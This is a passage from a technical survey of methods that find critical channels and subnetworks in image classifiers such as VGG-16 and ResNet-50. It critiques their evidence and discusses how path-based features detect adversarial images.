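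Each of the 50,000 images has its own path and its own six channels, so the accuracy of 36.95% does not show that VGG-16 would lose half its accuracy without one fixed set of six. Ghorbani and Zou showed something closer to that for Inception-v3, where they removed the same ten filters for every image. The sets of six in VGG-16 may overlap a good deal. Counting how often each channel appears in them would show how much, but Wang and colleagues do not give such a count.

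Choosing channels for a single image also makes severe damage easier to achieve. The gates identify channels that support the network's answer to one photograph, and the test measures whether the network still gives that answer when those channels are suppressed. Researchers can choose channels for a whole class using some images and test them on others, but for a single image, the only other images they can test on are slightly altered copies.

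The natural safeguard is a matched random control for each image, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports one. The omission probably matters little at the beginning of the curve. Suppressing six random channels out of 4,224 is unlikely to halve a network's correct answers, given that removing 20 random filters from Inception-v3 made no difference. The omission matters much more by the end of the curve, where suppressing a whole path removes 571 channels, or 13.5% of the total. Randomly removing about 10% of the filters was enough to break Inception-v3, so suppressing 571 random channels might have ruined VGG-16 as well.

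It would be important to match the random control to the path layer by layer. When *DRNet* combined the gates for aeroplanes and trucks in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers kept most of their channels and the later layers kept few. If the paths for ImageNet are distributed similarly, a random draw from the whole network would suppress few channels in the early layers and make the control look less harmful than it should.

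The control is still needed when the two orders of suppression are compared, because both orders suppress the same channels and end with the whole path gone. Comparing them can show whether channels with large gates matter more than those with small gates, but not how much the channels outside the path matter. Wang and colleagues present the second order only as a curve, without giving numbers in the text, and they describe the damage in both cases as severe even when a small fraction of the path is missing. If channels with small gates are also needed, whether a gate is open may be more informative than its exact value.

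Later work on other kinds of network has included random controls. *SPARK* (2026) set channels to zero in models that sharpen low-resolution images. Removing the top-ranked channels greatly reduced image quality, while removing random or bottom-ranked channels had little effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied features, which are recurring patterns that an auxiliary network extracts from a language model's activations. It trained a weight for each feature with an L1 penalty, much like a gate, but limited the weights to between 0 and 1, so they could not amplify a feature. It compared removing the 16 features with the largest weights to removing 16 random features.

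One random set is not enough, however, as *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) illustrates. Suppressing 140 channels that responded to an optical illusion reduced a measure of the illusion inside the network by 43.8%. The same test with 500 random sets of 140 channels from the same layer gave an average reduction of only 4.7%, but 95% of the results lay between an increase of 21.4% and a reduction of 28.2%. A single random set could therefore have made the chosen channels look far more or far less special than they were. For VGG-16, testing a handful of random sets per image would take little compute, since each needs only one run of the network.

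### Similar images have similar gates

An image's gates form a vector with 4,224 entries. Wang and colleagues used these vectors to study how the network processes different images, first layer by layer and then within single categories.

To compare layers, they plotted the gates of all 50,000 images, one layer at a time, using t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat map so that similar ones end up close together. In VGG-16's early layers, the categories were mixed. They separated more in later layers, and by the tenth convolutional layer the gates already distinguished categories fairly well. AlexNet and ResNet-50 showed the same trend, although the separation in AlexNet's last layers was weaker than in the two deeper networks.

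They also clustered the images with two algorithms and compared the clusters with the true categories using three scores, each equal to 1 for a perfect match. Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains a single category, completeness is high if each category falls in a single cluster, and the V-measure combines the two. All three scores tended to rise from the first layer to the last with both algorithms.

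This trend is to be expected, because the training objective includes the network's prediction, which is correct for about 71% of the images, and channels in later layers respond to more specific things anyway. The ordinary activations might show a similar trend, but Wang and colleagues did not cluster them layer by layer, so we can't tell how much the gates add to what the activations already show.

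The groups within a category are more interesting, because the images in them share a label. Clustering the complete vectors for images of tench, a freshwater fish, gave one group of fish seen from the side, another of crouching anglers holding their catch, and a third of pictures that are hard to classify, including one that had been rotated. Photographs of acoustic guitars split into singers on a stage, guitars seen from the front, and a group of hard-to-classify pictures, one of which showed only a little of the instrument in a corner. Among the bald eagles, one picture of two birds in a distant tree formed a group by itself. The network evidently reaches the same label using somewhat different channels, as Vu and colleagues later found for single goldfish and shoals.

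To check that people see these groups too, Wang and colleagues chose 100 categories at random and clustered the images in each by their channel gates. For comparison, they also clustered the images by the activations after VGG-16's last pooling step and by the gates of the Feedback network, an earlier method that learns a separate gate for every position of every channel. Online workers saw the three main groups from two of these clusterings and chose the clustering whose groups looked more uniform.

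| Rival | Preferred channel gates | Preferred the rival | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last pooling activations | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Feedback network gates | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Four workers judged each category. If that made 400 judgements per comparison, the first result, about 208 votes against 88, is far beyond chance, but the second, 152 against 140, could easily be luck. The channel gates also had an advantage in the first comparison because they describe all 13 convolutional layers, while the rival activations come only from the end of the network. Comparing the gates with average activations from every layer would have shown whether people prefer the gates themselves or just a representation that covers more of the network.

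Wang and colleagues emphasise that their method needs only about 4,000 gates for VGG-16, while the Feedback network needs about 13 million. For the human evaluation, though, they averaged the Feedback gates over all positions to get one number per channel, so the workers judged descriptions of about the same length.

Since images of one kind have similar gates, the gates learned on some images should be useful for others of the same kind. *DRNet* tested this on CIFAR-10 by averaging the gates of 100 training images per category. To distinguish aeroplanes from trucks, it ran only the channels with a high enough average for either category, which were 33% of VGG-16's channels. Accuracy was 98.85%, compared with 99.00% for the full network. For cats and dogs, it ran 40% of the channels, and accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.85%. Both tasks are easier than the original, because the network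 chooses between two categories instead of ten. The results also don't show whether the full network would fail without those channels.

Wang and colleagues used the vectors to detect images altered to deceive the network. Three of the four researchers then extracted one subnetwork for each class, rather than for each image, in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019).

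## Subnetworks for a class and the detection of adversarial images

Gates trained on one photograph of a dog show which channels can reproduce the network's answer for that photograph, but they may not work for other photographs of dogs. In *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, Wang, Hu and Su (2019) therefore trained gates on many images at once and obtained one subnetwork for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used these subnetworks to compare classes, locate objects in photographs and detect images altered to fool the network.

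### Gates for a whole class

The objective resembles the one for a single image, but its target is one logit instead of the probabilities of all categories. Let $z_c(x)$ be the intact network's logit for class $c$, and let $z_c(x; \Lambda)$ be the same logit when the gates have the values $\Lambda$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1, which Wang, Hu and Su treat as the probability that the image belongs to class $c$. With $p = \sigma(z_c(x))$ and $q = \sigma(z_c(x; \Lambda))$, training minimises

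$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big[ -p \log q - (1 - p) \log (1 - q) \big] \;+\; \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

over a set of images $D$, again with $\gamma = 0.05$. The expression in square brackets is the binary cross-entropy, which is cross-entropy for a question with two possible answers.

Only about one ImageNet photograph in 1,000 shows a given class, so gates that kept the logit low for every image would fit almost the whole collection. Each epoch (one pass through the training images) therefore uses all 1,000 images of the class and 1,000 drawn at random from the other classes. Training lasts five epochs, or about 160 updates of 64 images each. The final gates are those with the lowest loss, provided the kept fraction is below 0.5.

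Using a single logit changes what the gates preserve. Suppose the class's logit is 4 and the only other logit is 2. If both fall by 3, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the sigmoid of the class's logit falls from 0.98 to 0.73, so the objective penalises the change. If instead the class's logit stays at 4 and the other rises to 4.5, the network gives the wrong answer but the objective doesn't change. A class subnetwork can therefore be good at detecting dogs but bad at choosing between "dog" and 999 other classes.

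Wang, Hu and Su write that the subnetworks perform comparably to the full model, but give no accuracy figures for them. They also don't suppress a class's channels in the intact network, so their experiments cannot show that the network needs those channels to recognise the class.

Wang, Hu and Su compare classes by mapping the 1,000 sets of gates so that similar sets lie close together. Classes with related meanings tend to be neighbours. For example, French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog form one group, and several breeds of dog form another. A third group contains airliner, lighthouse and boathouse, which are not closely related in meaning but often appear against sky or water, so the gates may reflect typical backgrounds as well as objects. Wang, Hu and Su do not measure how closely similarity between gates follows similarity between classes.

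### Locating objects with a class subnetwork

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a logit. Many methods compute one by sending gradients, or similar signals, backwards from the logit to the image, so switching off channels can change the map. Wang, Hu and Su computed maps with the full network and with the subnetwork for the class in question. They used each map to place a box around the object and counted how often the box was wrong. The table gives these localisation errors on ImageNet's validation images, in per cent, with the full network's error first.

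| Saliency method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 46.11 → 44.80 | 48.01 → 44.21 | 49.20 → 41.64 |
| Deconvolution | 49.61 → 47.00 | 49.87 → 46.85 | 47.26 → 50.32 |
| Guided backpropagation | 43.05 → 42.20 | 41.66 → 40.83 | 47.52 → 40.25 |
| GradCAM | 54.13 → 51.48 | 49.21 → 46.94 | 42.63 → 45.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.01 → 42.71 | 43.05 → 41.05 | 47.60 → 41.85 |
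| SmoothGrad | 48.72 → 47.01 | 53.57 → 47.75 | 52.37 → 51.98 |

The error fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. It rose for deconvolution and GradCAM on ResNet-50, and Wang, Hu and Su do not discuss these increases. The GradCAM increase matters more because GradCAM was the most accurate of the six methods on the full ResNet-50. Someone who already uses the best method for each network would reduce the error by about 0.8 points on AlexNet and VGG-16, and by 2.4 points on ResNet-50 after switching from GradCAM to guided backpropagation. These gains are smaller than those in most rows of the table.

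A useful control would be to draw the maps with a random subnetwork of the same size, or with the subnetwork for a different class. If those maps improved too, fewer channels might just produce less clutter. Without such a control, the lower errors are only weak evidence that the gates found the right channels for each class.

In *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2020) define a critical subnetwork as a group of important channels across layers that, if suppressed to zero, would severely worsen test performance. Like the condition $D(S) > \tau$, this definition applies to whole sets of channels. They also report more accurate visual explanations and propose two ways to detect adversarial images, using the properties of subnetworks for single images and for classes.

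### Other ways to find a subnetwork for a class

Learned gates are one of several ways to choose units for a class. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018) uses a score that requires no training. A filter's score for a class is its mean absolute activation on images of the class, multiplied by the size of the class logit's gradient with respect to that activation. This is close to the Taylor score but ignores the gradient's sign, so a filter that lowers the class's logit can score as highly as one that raises it.

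For each class, the subnetwork of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 contained the top 10% of filters in each of the last six convolutional layers (52 out of 512) and all the filters in the earlier layers. The biases of the final layer were set to zero. On average, the subnetworks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others, so the chosen filters are nearly enough to recognise a class but not to reject other images. CIFAR-10's standard test set has 1,000 images of each class and 9,000 of the rest, so an average subnetwork would accept about 986 images correctly and 990 wrongly.

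*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) selects connections instead of channels. The method starts at the output neuron for the predicted class, whose value is a sum of products, each an input activation times a weight. It takes the smallest set of products that adds up to at least a share $\theta$ of that value, then repeats this for every neuron that supplied one of them, back to the first layer. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, the paper's usual setting, and a neuron's value of 2.0 is the sum of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The two largest products add up to 1.5, more than half of 2.0, so those two connections join the path. A connection with a negative product never joins, even if the prediction depends on it lowering a neuron's value.

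Each connection is either on an image's path or off it, so Qiu and colleagues combine the paths of many images by taking every connection that appears in at least one of them. A class path combines the paths of all the correctly classified training images in that class. The combined path for all the training images contains 17.2% of the connections in VGG-16 and 22.2% in ResNet-50. They write that accuracy drops as soon as they begin deactivating parts of this path, but the main text gives no figures and no comparison with deactivating random connections.

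Qiu and colleagues compared the class paths of every pair of digits in LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The number of connections that two paths share, divided by the number that are in at least one of them, was about 0.5 on average. It was highest for 5 and 8, at 0.60, and the digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average of about 0.35. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that different classes use distinct parts of the network. But if two paths have the same number of connections, a ratio of 0.5 means that each shares two thirds of its connections with the other. Yu and colleagues, however, describe the critical paths of different classes as almost exclusive. The results need not conflict, because Yu and colleagues looked only at late layers, where filters are more specialised.

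The datapaths of Cao and colleagues are sets of whole channels, like the subnetworks of Wang, Hu and Su. A datapath is the smallest set of channels that keeps the network's prediction. To make the search manageable, they give each channel $k$ a number $z_k$ between 0 and 1 and minimise

$$\big(p(x) - p(x; z)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k + \gamma \sum_j \lVert z^{(j)} - z \rVert_2,$$

where $p$ is the network's prediction and the $z^{(j)}$ are the datapaths already extracted for other images. These numbers cannot exceed 1, so they cannot amplify a channel as the gates of the routing-path method can. The last term favours channels that the earlier datapaths also use. It is there because of near-duplicates such as the two channels that detect a deer's head: without it, similar images could get different datapaths by chance.

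That makes datapaths easier to compare without making them critical sets. In a 2018 version of the work, Cao and colleagues extracted one common datapath for a whole set of images, expecting it to be more representative than a datapath for one image. They also showed that activation alone is a poor guide, since the most active neuron for a picture of a sheepdog had learned to detect a ball.

### How an adversarial image changes its path

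An adversarial image is a copy of an ordinary image with small, deliberate changes, usually invisible to people, that make a network misclassify it. The attacker may aim for a particular wrong class (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong class (a non-targeted attack). In their work on routing paths, Wang and colleagues made targeted images by repeating the step

$$x_t = \text{clip}\Big(x_{t-1} - 0.01 \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_{t-1}),\, y^*)\big)\Big)$$

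ten times, where $L$ is the cross-entropy to the target class $y^*$ and clipping keeps every pixel in the permitted range. Each step moves each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the target class more likely.

They then learned gates for the original image, the altered copy and 50 ordinary images of the target class, and compared the gates layer by layer. When they altered a picture of a tabby cat so that VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel, the copy's gates matched the original's in the early layers. In later layers, the copy's gates became less like the original's and more like those of real car wheels. The early layers receive almost the same pixels as before, so their activations hardly change. The last layers must produce a different answer, which requires channels that support "car wheel".

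The method guarantees part of this result because it trains the gates to preserve whatever the network predicts. For the altered cat, it therefore selects channels that support "car wheel". Wang and colleagues conclude that the change of path is the main cause of the error, but the same change would appear if it were only a consequence of the wrong prediction. The adversarial image is distinctive because it combines early gates typical of a cat with late gates typical of a wheel. When the target was "tiger cat", a class very close to tabby, the paths overlapped so much that the change was hard to see.

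Methods without learned gates show similar changes. For each layer, Qiu and colleagues measured what share of an image's path lies inside the class path of the predicted class. In LeNet, this share was almost 1 for ordinary test images and mostly lower for adversarial ones. In AlexNet, the difference was largest where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones. They also traced the path back from the network's second choice of class. For this path, adversarial images had the higher share, because the second choice for an altered image is often the original image's correct class.

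*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) also found the change in ordinary activations. Clean images in a ResNet-20 became more similar to the average of their class from layer to layer, while adversarial images deviated from this pattern. At the best threshold, this difference was enough to detect 80.28% of the adversarial images. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead compared the active routes through fully connected networks. Attacks increased the overlap between the routes for different classes, and training on adversarial images limited this increase. Evidently, a network processes an altered image partly as it would an image of another class, and researchers can observe this without first identifying the critical channels.

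Cao and colleagues looked for a stricter pattern in ResNet-101. They compared the datapath of an adversarial image with those of its original and of an ordinary image from the wrong class. They counted the pattern as present only if the adversarial datapath moved steadily towards the wrong class, relative to the original, through all of the last eight layers. They tested this on 100 classes, matching each adversarial image with the ordinary image whose datapath was most similar. The pattern appeared in 4.2% of cases with their datapaths and 1.1% with learned gates. They take the higher rate to mean that their method is better, but this assumes that the pattern exists. Both rates are low, so the pattern is at best uncommon under this test.

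They also asked an expert to trace why the network classified an altered image of a panda as a guenon monkey. An early channel for black-and-white boundaries failed to respond to the panda's ear, and so did a later channel for ear-like black circles. The noise also activated an eye detector in the same corner of the picture, followed by a channel for monkey faces. This causal explanation is plausible, but nobody tested whether restoring the boundary channel's activation would make the network classify the image as a panda again.

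### Detecting adversarial images

If adversarial images have unusual paths, a second classifier can learn to detect the images from those paths. Such a detector is usually measured by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more likely to be adversarial than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

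Wang and colleagues trained detectors on VGG-16's complete gate vectors. They took 1, 5 or 10 training images per class, made a targeted adversarial copy of each, and tested on one new image per class and its adversarial copy. The best detector overall, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had AUCs of 0.905, 0.919 and 0.915 respectively. An earlier method, which looks for inconsistent features, had a reported AUC of 0.847. In the supplement, gradient boosting's AUCs were 0.753 to 0.785 on AlexNet and 0.926 to 0.935 on ResNet-50. With 50 training and 50 test images per class on VGG-16, its AUC was 0.922, so the result from the small test set was not misleading.

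These scores are for targeted attacks with randomly assigned target classes, which favours the detector. Wang and colleagues left out non-targeted attacks because those mostly lead to a class similar to the original, and similar classes have paths that are hard to tell apart.

Qiu and colleagues did test non-targeted attacks. Their detector is a weighted sum of the path shares in each layer for the network's first- and second-ranked classes. They fitted the weights on a tenth of the adversarial images, pooled from all the attacks, and tested the detector on the rest.

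| Attack | How it alters the image | LeNet | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one small step for every pixel | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BIM | repeated small steps for every pixel | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| DeepFool | a small overall change that crosses into another class | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| JSMA | changes to a few pixels | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | a small overall change found by optimisation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

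On AlexNet, the AUC for detecting the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0.86 to 0.94 when the attack was targeted. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes that a fixed target requires. The distance between the two classes could also contribute, as in the cat examples.

They also trained detectors on learned gates for AlexNet and found that their own detectors did better on most attacks, especially non-targeted ones. The exceptions were adversarial patches and random images, where the simple weighted sum did slightly worse on their paths than on gates. Their detector also worked better on kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. Its inputs are a few similarities per layer, far fewer than the 1,152 gates, so it is less likely to overfit to one attack.

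Extracting a path from AlexNet took them 1.4 seconds, and learning the gates took 106 seconds. Learning the gates takes thirty training steps on one image, which should not take that long on a modern graphics card, so their implementation may account for part of the difference. For every kind of image except random noise, detection on AlexNet stopped improving once the path covered the last three layers, all fully connected. The convolutional channels added little to this detector, so its success is very little evidence about which convolutional channels are critical.

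Wang, Hu and Su used class subnetworks to improve a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from a class's average, allowing for the features' usual spread. An image is suspicious if it is far from every class. The original detector computes the averages and the spread from the full network's activations, but theirs uses the activations of each class's own subnetwork.

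When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, the subnetworks raised the AUC in 9 of 12 comparisons across four attacks and three collections of small images. The average gain was only 0.004. The largest gain was from 0.9165 to 0.9441, for Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. The largest loss was from 0.8393 to 0.8244, for DeepFool on the same collection. The effects were larger when they trained the detector only on FGSM and tested it on other attacks. The table gives the plain Mahalanobis score first.

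| Attack not used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.9891 → 0.9911 | 0.9638 → 0.9584 | 0.9539 → 0.9638 |
| DeepFool | 0.7806 → 0.8245 | 0.8195 → 0.7780 | 0.7220 → 0.7875 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.9390 → 0.9562 | 0.9096 → 0.9256 | 0.8673 → 0.9109 |

Seven of the nine scores improved, by up to 0.066, but the score for detecting DeepFool on CIFAR-100 worsened by 0.042. Wang, Hu and Su do not report how much the scores vary between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger gains suggest that class subnetworks can help a detector recognize unfamiliar attacks, though not reliably.

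All these attacks were designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to evade it by giving the altered image an ordinary activation path. *Ptolemy* (2020) tested this on a detector that uses such paths, by pushing the activations of adversarial images towards those of a harmless image. Detection became less accurate as the attack imitated more layers, and its accuracy fell below that for ordinary attacks. The AUCs above therefore do not show how well the detectors would work against attackers who try to evade them.

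### Replacing a few channels with their adversarial values

In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) tested which channels carry an attack into the network. They ran the network on a clean image, replaced some first-layer channels with their values on the adversarial copy, and ran the later layers on the result. This is counterfactual replacement, with the adversarial copy as the altered input. They used only images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy was 100% before any replacement.

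In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer has 16 channels. With a strong attack called Auto-PGD, replacing a single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19%, and replacing the worst set of three lowered it by 98%. Coppola and Lee tested all 560 possible sets of three. Most had little effect, so the damage depends on which channels are replaced and not just on how many. Testing every set of three in the layer is also a more thorough control than testing a few at random. In a larger network with 32 first-layer channels, some sets of four lowered accuracy by more than 50%.

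Replacing the same three channels was not enough with Carlini–Wagner or with an attack that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. With these attacks, accuracy collapsed only when Coppola and Lee replaced nearly all 16 channels. But the sets of channels that changed the logits most under one attack also tended to change them most under the others. Channels whose filters had larger weights were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because larger weights amplify the noise along with the image.

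This is compatible with the finding that adversarial and original images have similar gates in early layers. A gate is one number for a whole channel, so two images can have the same gate for a channel even if their feature maps differ slightly, and later layers can turn that difference into a wrong answer. Early gates are therefore a poor guide to where an attack first affects the network.

Vulnerable channels are not necessarily critical either, because adversarial values also supply false information. To find out whether the ResNet-20 needs those three channels for clean images, one would have to suppress them and compare the drop in performance with the drop from suppressing each of the other 559 sets of three.

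## Preserving a prediction compared with being critical to it

Learned gates and datapaths both come from searching for a small set of channels that preserves the network's prediction. Khakzar and colleagues argue that such a search doesn't necessarily find critical channels.

1. In a ReLU network, a positive activation means that a feature is present in the image, and zero means that it is absent.
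2. A unit that is dead on an image therefore contributes nothing to the network's answer.
3. Suppressing active units changes the inputs to later units, which can activate some that were dead.
4. The search only checks how small the set is and how well it reproduces the output, so it can select units activated in this way.

The search may therefore return a set of units that had no part in the original computation. Khakzar and colleagues regard such a pathway as artificial, even if it reproduces the output perfectly.

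Four units are enough to see this happen. Suppose that an image gives two units in one layer the activations $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and that the next layer computes

$$d = \text{ReLU}(b - 2a), \qquad e = \text{ReLU}(a), \qquad \text{output} = d + e.$$

| Suppressed units | $d$ | $e$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b, d$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a, e$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $e$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
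| $a, d$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $a$ and $e$ suppressed, $b$ and $d$ produce the right output by themselves, so $\{b, d\}$ is a preserving subnetwork. But in the intact network, $d$ is dead and $b$ feeds only $d$, so suppressing both has no effect.

The example also shows a problem with the second premise. Suppressing $a$ alone does no harm, because $d$ becomes active and replaces $e$. Only suppressing $a$ and $d$ together brings the output down to 0, so $\{a, d\}$ is a minimal critical set that includes a dead unit. The proof that dead units have a Shapley value of zero considers only sets of units from the same layer, and suppressing a unit can't activate another unit in its own layer. If the sets can include units from both layers, $d$ has a Shapley value of 1/6, the same as $a$. A dead unit didn't contribute to the original output, but it can affect the output when other units are suppressed,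 which is what the definition of a critical set depends on.

### A greedy search designed to go wrong

To show that a preserving set can consist largely of such units, Khakzar and colleagues designed pathological greedy pruning, a search that deliberately looks for them.

1. Start with every unit in the set.
2. Give each unit its Taylor score, $|a \cdot df/da|$, which estimates how much the output would change without it.
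3. Remove the units with the lowest scores, but never one whose score is exactly zero.
4. Calculate the scores again, because the removal may have activated some of the remaining units and silenced others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the desired share of units is left.

Step 3 makes the search go wrong. Dead units have a score of zero, so an ordinary greedy search would remove them first. This search leaves them in place until they become active, while it keeps removing units that were active from the start. In the four-unit network, $a$ and $e$ each score 1 and the other two score 0. If the search removes $a$ first, $d$ becomes active and $e$ becomes inactive. The remaining units still output 1, but now through $d$.

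Khakzar and colleagues ran the search on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units. About 69% of the selected units were dead on the image in the intact network. Since the search was designed to find dead units, this result shows that the objective permits selecting them, not how often a sensible method would do so. They don't report how closely the selected units reproduced the original outputs.

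The 69% figure would be easier to interpret alongside a base rate, the share of all VGG-16's units that are dead on a typical image. If the base rate were 60%, about 60% of a random tenth of the units would be dead too, and 69% would be only slightly worse than chance. The base rate depends on what counts as a unit. Khakzar and colleagues write their formulas for single neurons, whereas the routing-path method has one gate per channel. A channel is dead only if it is zero at every position, so dead channels are less common than dead neurons.

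### Why the gates should start at 1

When Distillation Guided Routing started with its gates at 1, only about 8% of units were dead. The result was much further from the originally active units when the gates started at random values.

The objective and its best solutions are the same whether the gates start at 1 or at random values, but training starts from a different network. With every gate at 1, it starts from the intact network, and the penalty steadily lowers the gates of dead channels unless those channels become active. Random starting values average 0.5, and halving the output of each of 13 layers would, without biases, shrink the signal to about 1/8,000 of its size. The first gradients are then computed on a network that barely resembles the original, with different units active, and training may keep some of those units because the altered network depends on them.

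Wang and colleagues partly avoid the critique because they started their gates at 1 and trained them only briefly. Khakzar and colleagues accept that the resulting paths still contain roughly the critical neurons, which would explain why the paths looked meaningful. But the objective doesn't ensure this. A different optimiser or a longer run could move further from the intact network while satisfying the objective equally well.

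The dead-unit test also provides little evidence about whether the other 92% are critical. An active channel may have a duplicate, or it may feed only dead units, as $b$ does. The suppression experiment by Wang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Accuracy fell by almost 34 points when they suppressed the channels with the largest gates. Suppressing a dead channel by itself changes nothing, so suppressing active channels must have caused most of that drop.

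### Ranking units by their contribution

As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting the units that contributed most to the output. One version uses the Taylor score. The other uses integrated gradients, which approximate a Shapley value by averaging the gradient over a range of activations. If $a$ is the list of activations in one layer and $f$ is the output as a function of them, the contribution of unit $k$ is

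$$c_k = a_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a_k}\, d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ scales the activations from zero up to their actual values. Averaging the gradient along the way reduces errors in the Taylor score when the output is nonlinear in the activations. For example, the Taylor score for $\min(1, a)$ at $a = 3$ is 0. As $a$ goes from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 over the first third of the range and 0 over the rest, so its average is 1/3. The contribution is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the drop in the output when $a$ becomes zero.

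Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 passes through the network, while the Taylor score takes one. They then rank the units of all layers together and keep the highest-scoring share. Both scores are multiplied by the unit's activation, so neither version can select a dead unit as long as the cut-off is above zero. The absence of dead units among those selected is therefore not independent evidence for the method.

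A common ranking makes sense only if scores from different layers are comparable. Khakzar and colleagues justify it with a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{k \text{ in layer } i} c_k = f(x) - f(x;\, a^{i} \leftarrow 0).$$

The contributions in a layer add up to the change in the output when the whole layer is set to zero, so every score is a share of a change in the same output. But the number of channels in a layer still affects the ranking. If two layers have similar totals, the average channel in a layer with 64 channels scores about eight times as high as the average channel in a layer with 512.

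In the four-unit network, both scores are 1 for $a$ and $e$ and 0 for $b$ and $d$. The method therefore selects $\{a, e\}$, the units that produced the answer. But suppressing both units leaves the output at 1, because $d$ takes over. A unit can contribute a lot to an answer without being necessary for it, though units with large contributions are a reasonable place to start looking for critical ones.

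### Evidence from generated images and removed pixels

To see what the selected units respond to, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximised the network's output while only one pathway was available. For a picture of figs, with 2% of units kept, the contribution-based pathways produced an image containing figs. The pathways from greedy pruning and from gates with random starting values produced something like noise. For a picture of a bird, the highest-ranked unit in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye under the contribution methods and was related to feathers when gates started at 1. Under the other methods, it was unrelated to the picture.

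These pictures support the claim that the contribution methods select units that detect features of the image. But they are single examples and don't show what the network would do without those units. It might recognise the bird just as well without an eye detector if another channel detects the same eye.

The quantitative evidence concerns scores given to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues hold every unit outside the pathway at its original value, so that gradients pass only through the selected units. These units are all active and stay active under small changes to the image, so the output is a linear function of the pixels for images close to the original. The gradient of this function gives each pixel its score, and they call the method pathway gradient.

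Remove-and-retrain tests the scores by deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels, highest-scoring first, and training a new network on the altered images. If the deleted pixels were important, the new network should be less accurate. Without retraining, a network might fail on the altered images only because it had never seen any like them. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for CIFAR-10 and for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs; lower is better.

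| How the pixels are scored | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Taylor score on pixels | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway chosen by Taylor score | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway chosen by integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |

Scoring units first and then tracing them back to pixels worked much better than scoring pixels directly, and about as well as GradCAM. The methods ranked similarly in a second test, which removed the least important pixels first and didn't retrain the network.

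Khakzar and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the selected pathways correspond to critical features of the input. That claim concerns pixels, and neither test suppresses the selected units. Both tests run the altered images through a network with all its units working, which is a newly trained network in the first test and the original network in the second. Khakzar and colleagues also didn't test the pathways found by pruning, because they considered it pointless, so the results don't show that contribution-based pathways are better than learned gates even for finding critical pixels.

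A direct test of criticality would be to suppress the same number of units from each kind of pathway in the intact network and compare the effects with those of suppressing random units from the same layers.

### Searching for damage

Another option is to search for units whose removal does harm. Maini, Mozer and colleagues did this for single training images in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They gave 10% of the images in three collections, including CIFAR-10, random wrong labels for the network to memorise. After training, they took one image at a time and removed the channels or neurons most important to it until the network's prediction changed.

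Changing the prediction required removing significantly fewer units for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled ones, often only about five. The removed units were scattered over several layers, and their distribution was similar for both kinds of image. Each set is critical by construction, since the search stops only when the prediction changes, but this holds only for that one prediction. A memorised label may be easy to change because the rest of the network pushes the output towards another label.

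Maini and colleagues also trained networks to memorise in known neurons, by keeping some neurons active for all images and reserving others for particular images. Switching off the reserved neurons lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's mislabelled images from 99% to 3%, with only a minor effect on the correctly labelled training images. In this network, the reserved neurons are both critical to the memorised labels and specific to them, but only because training stored the labels there.

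### Knowledge-critical subnetworks

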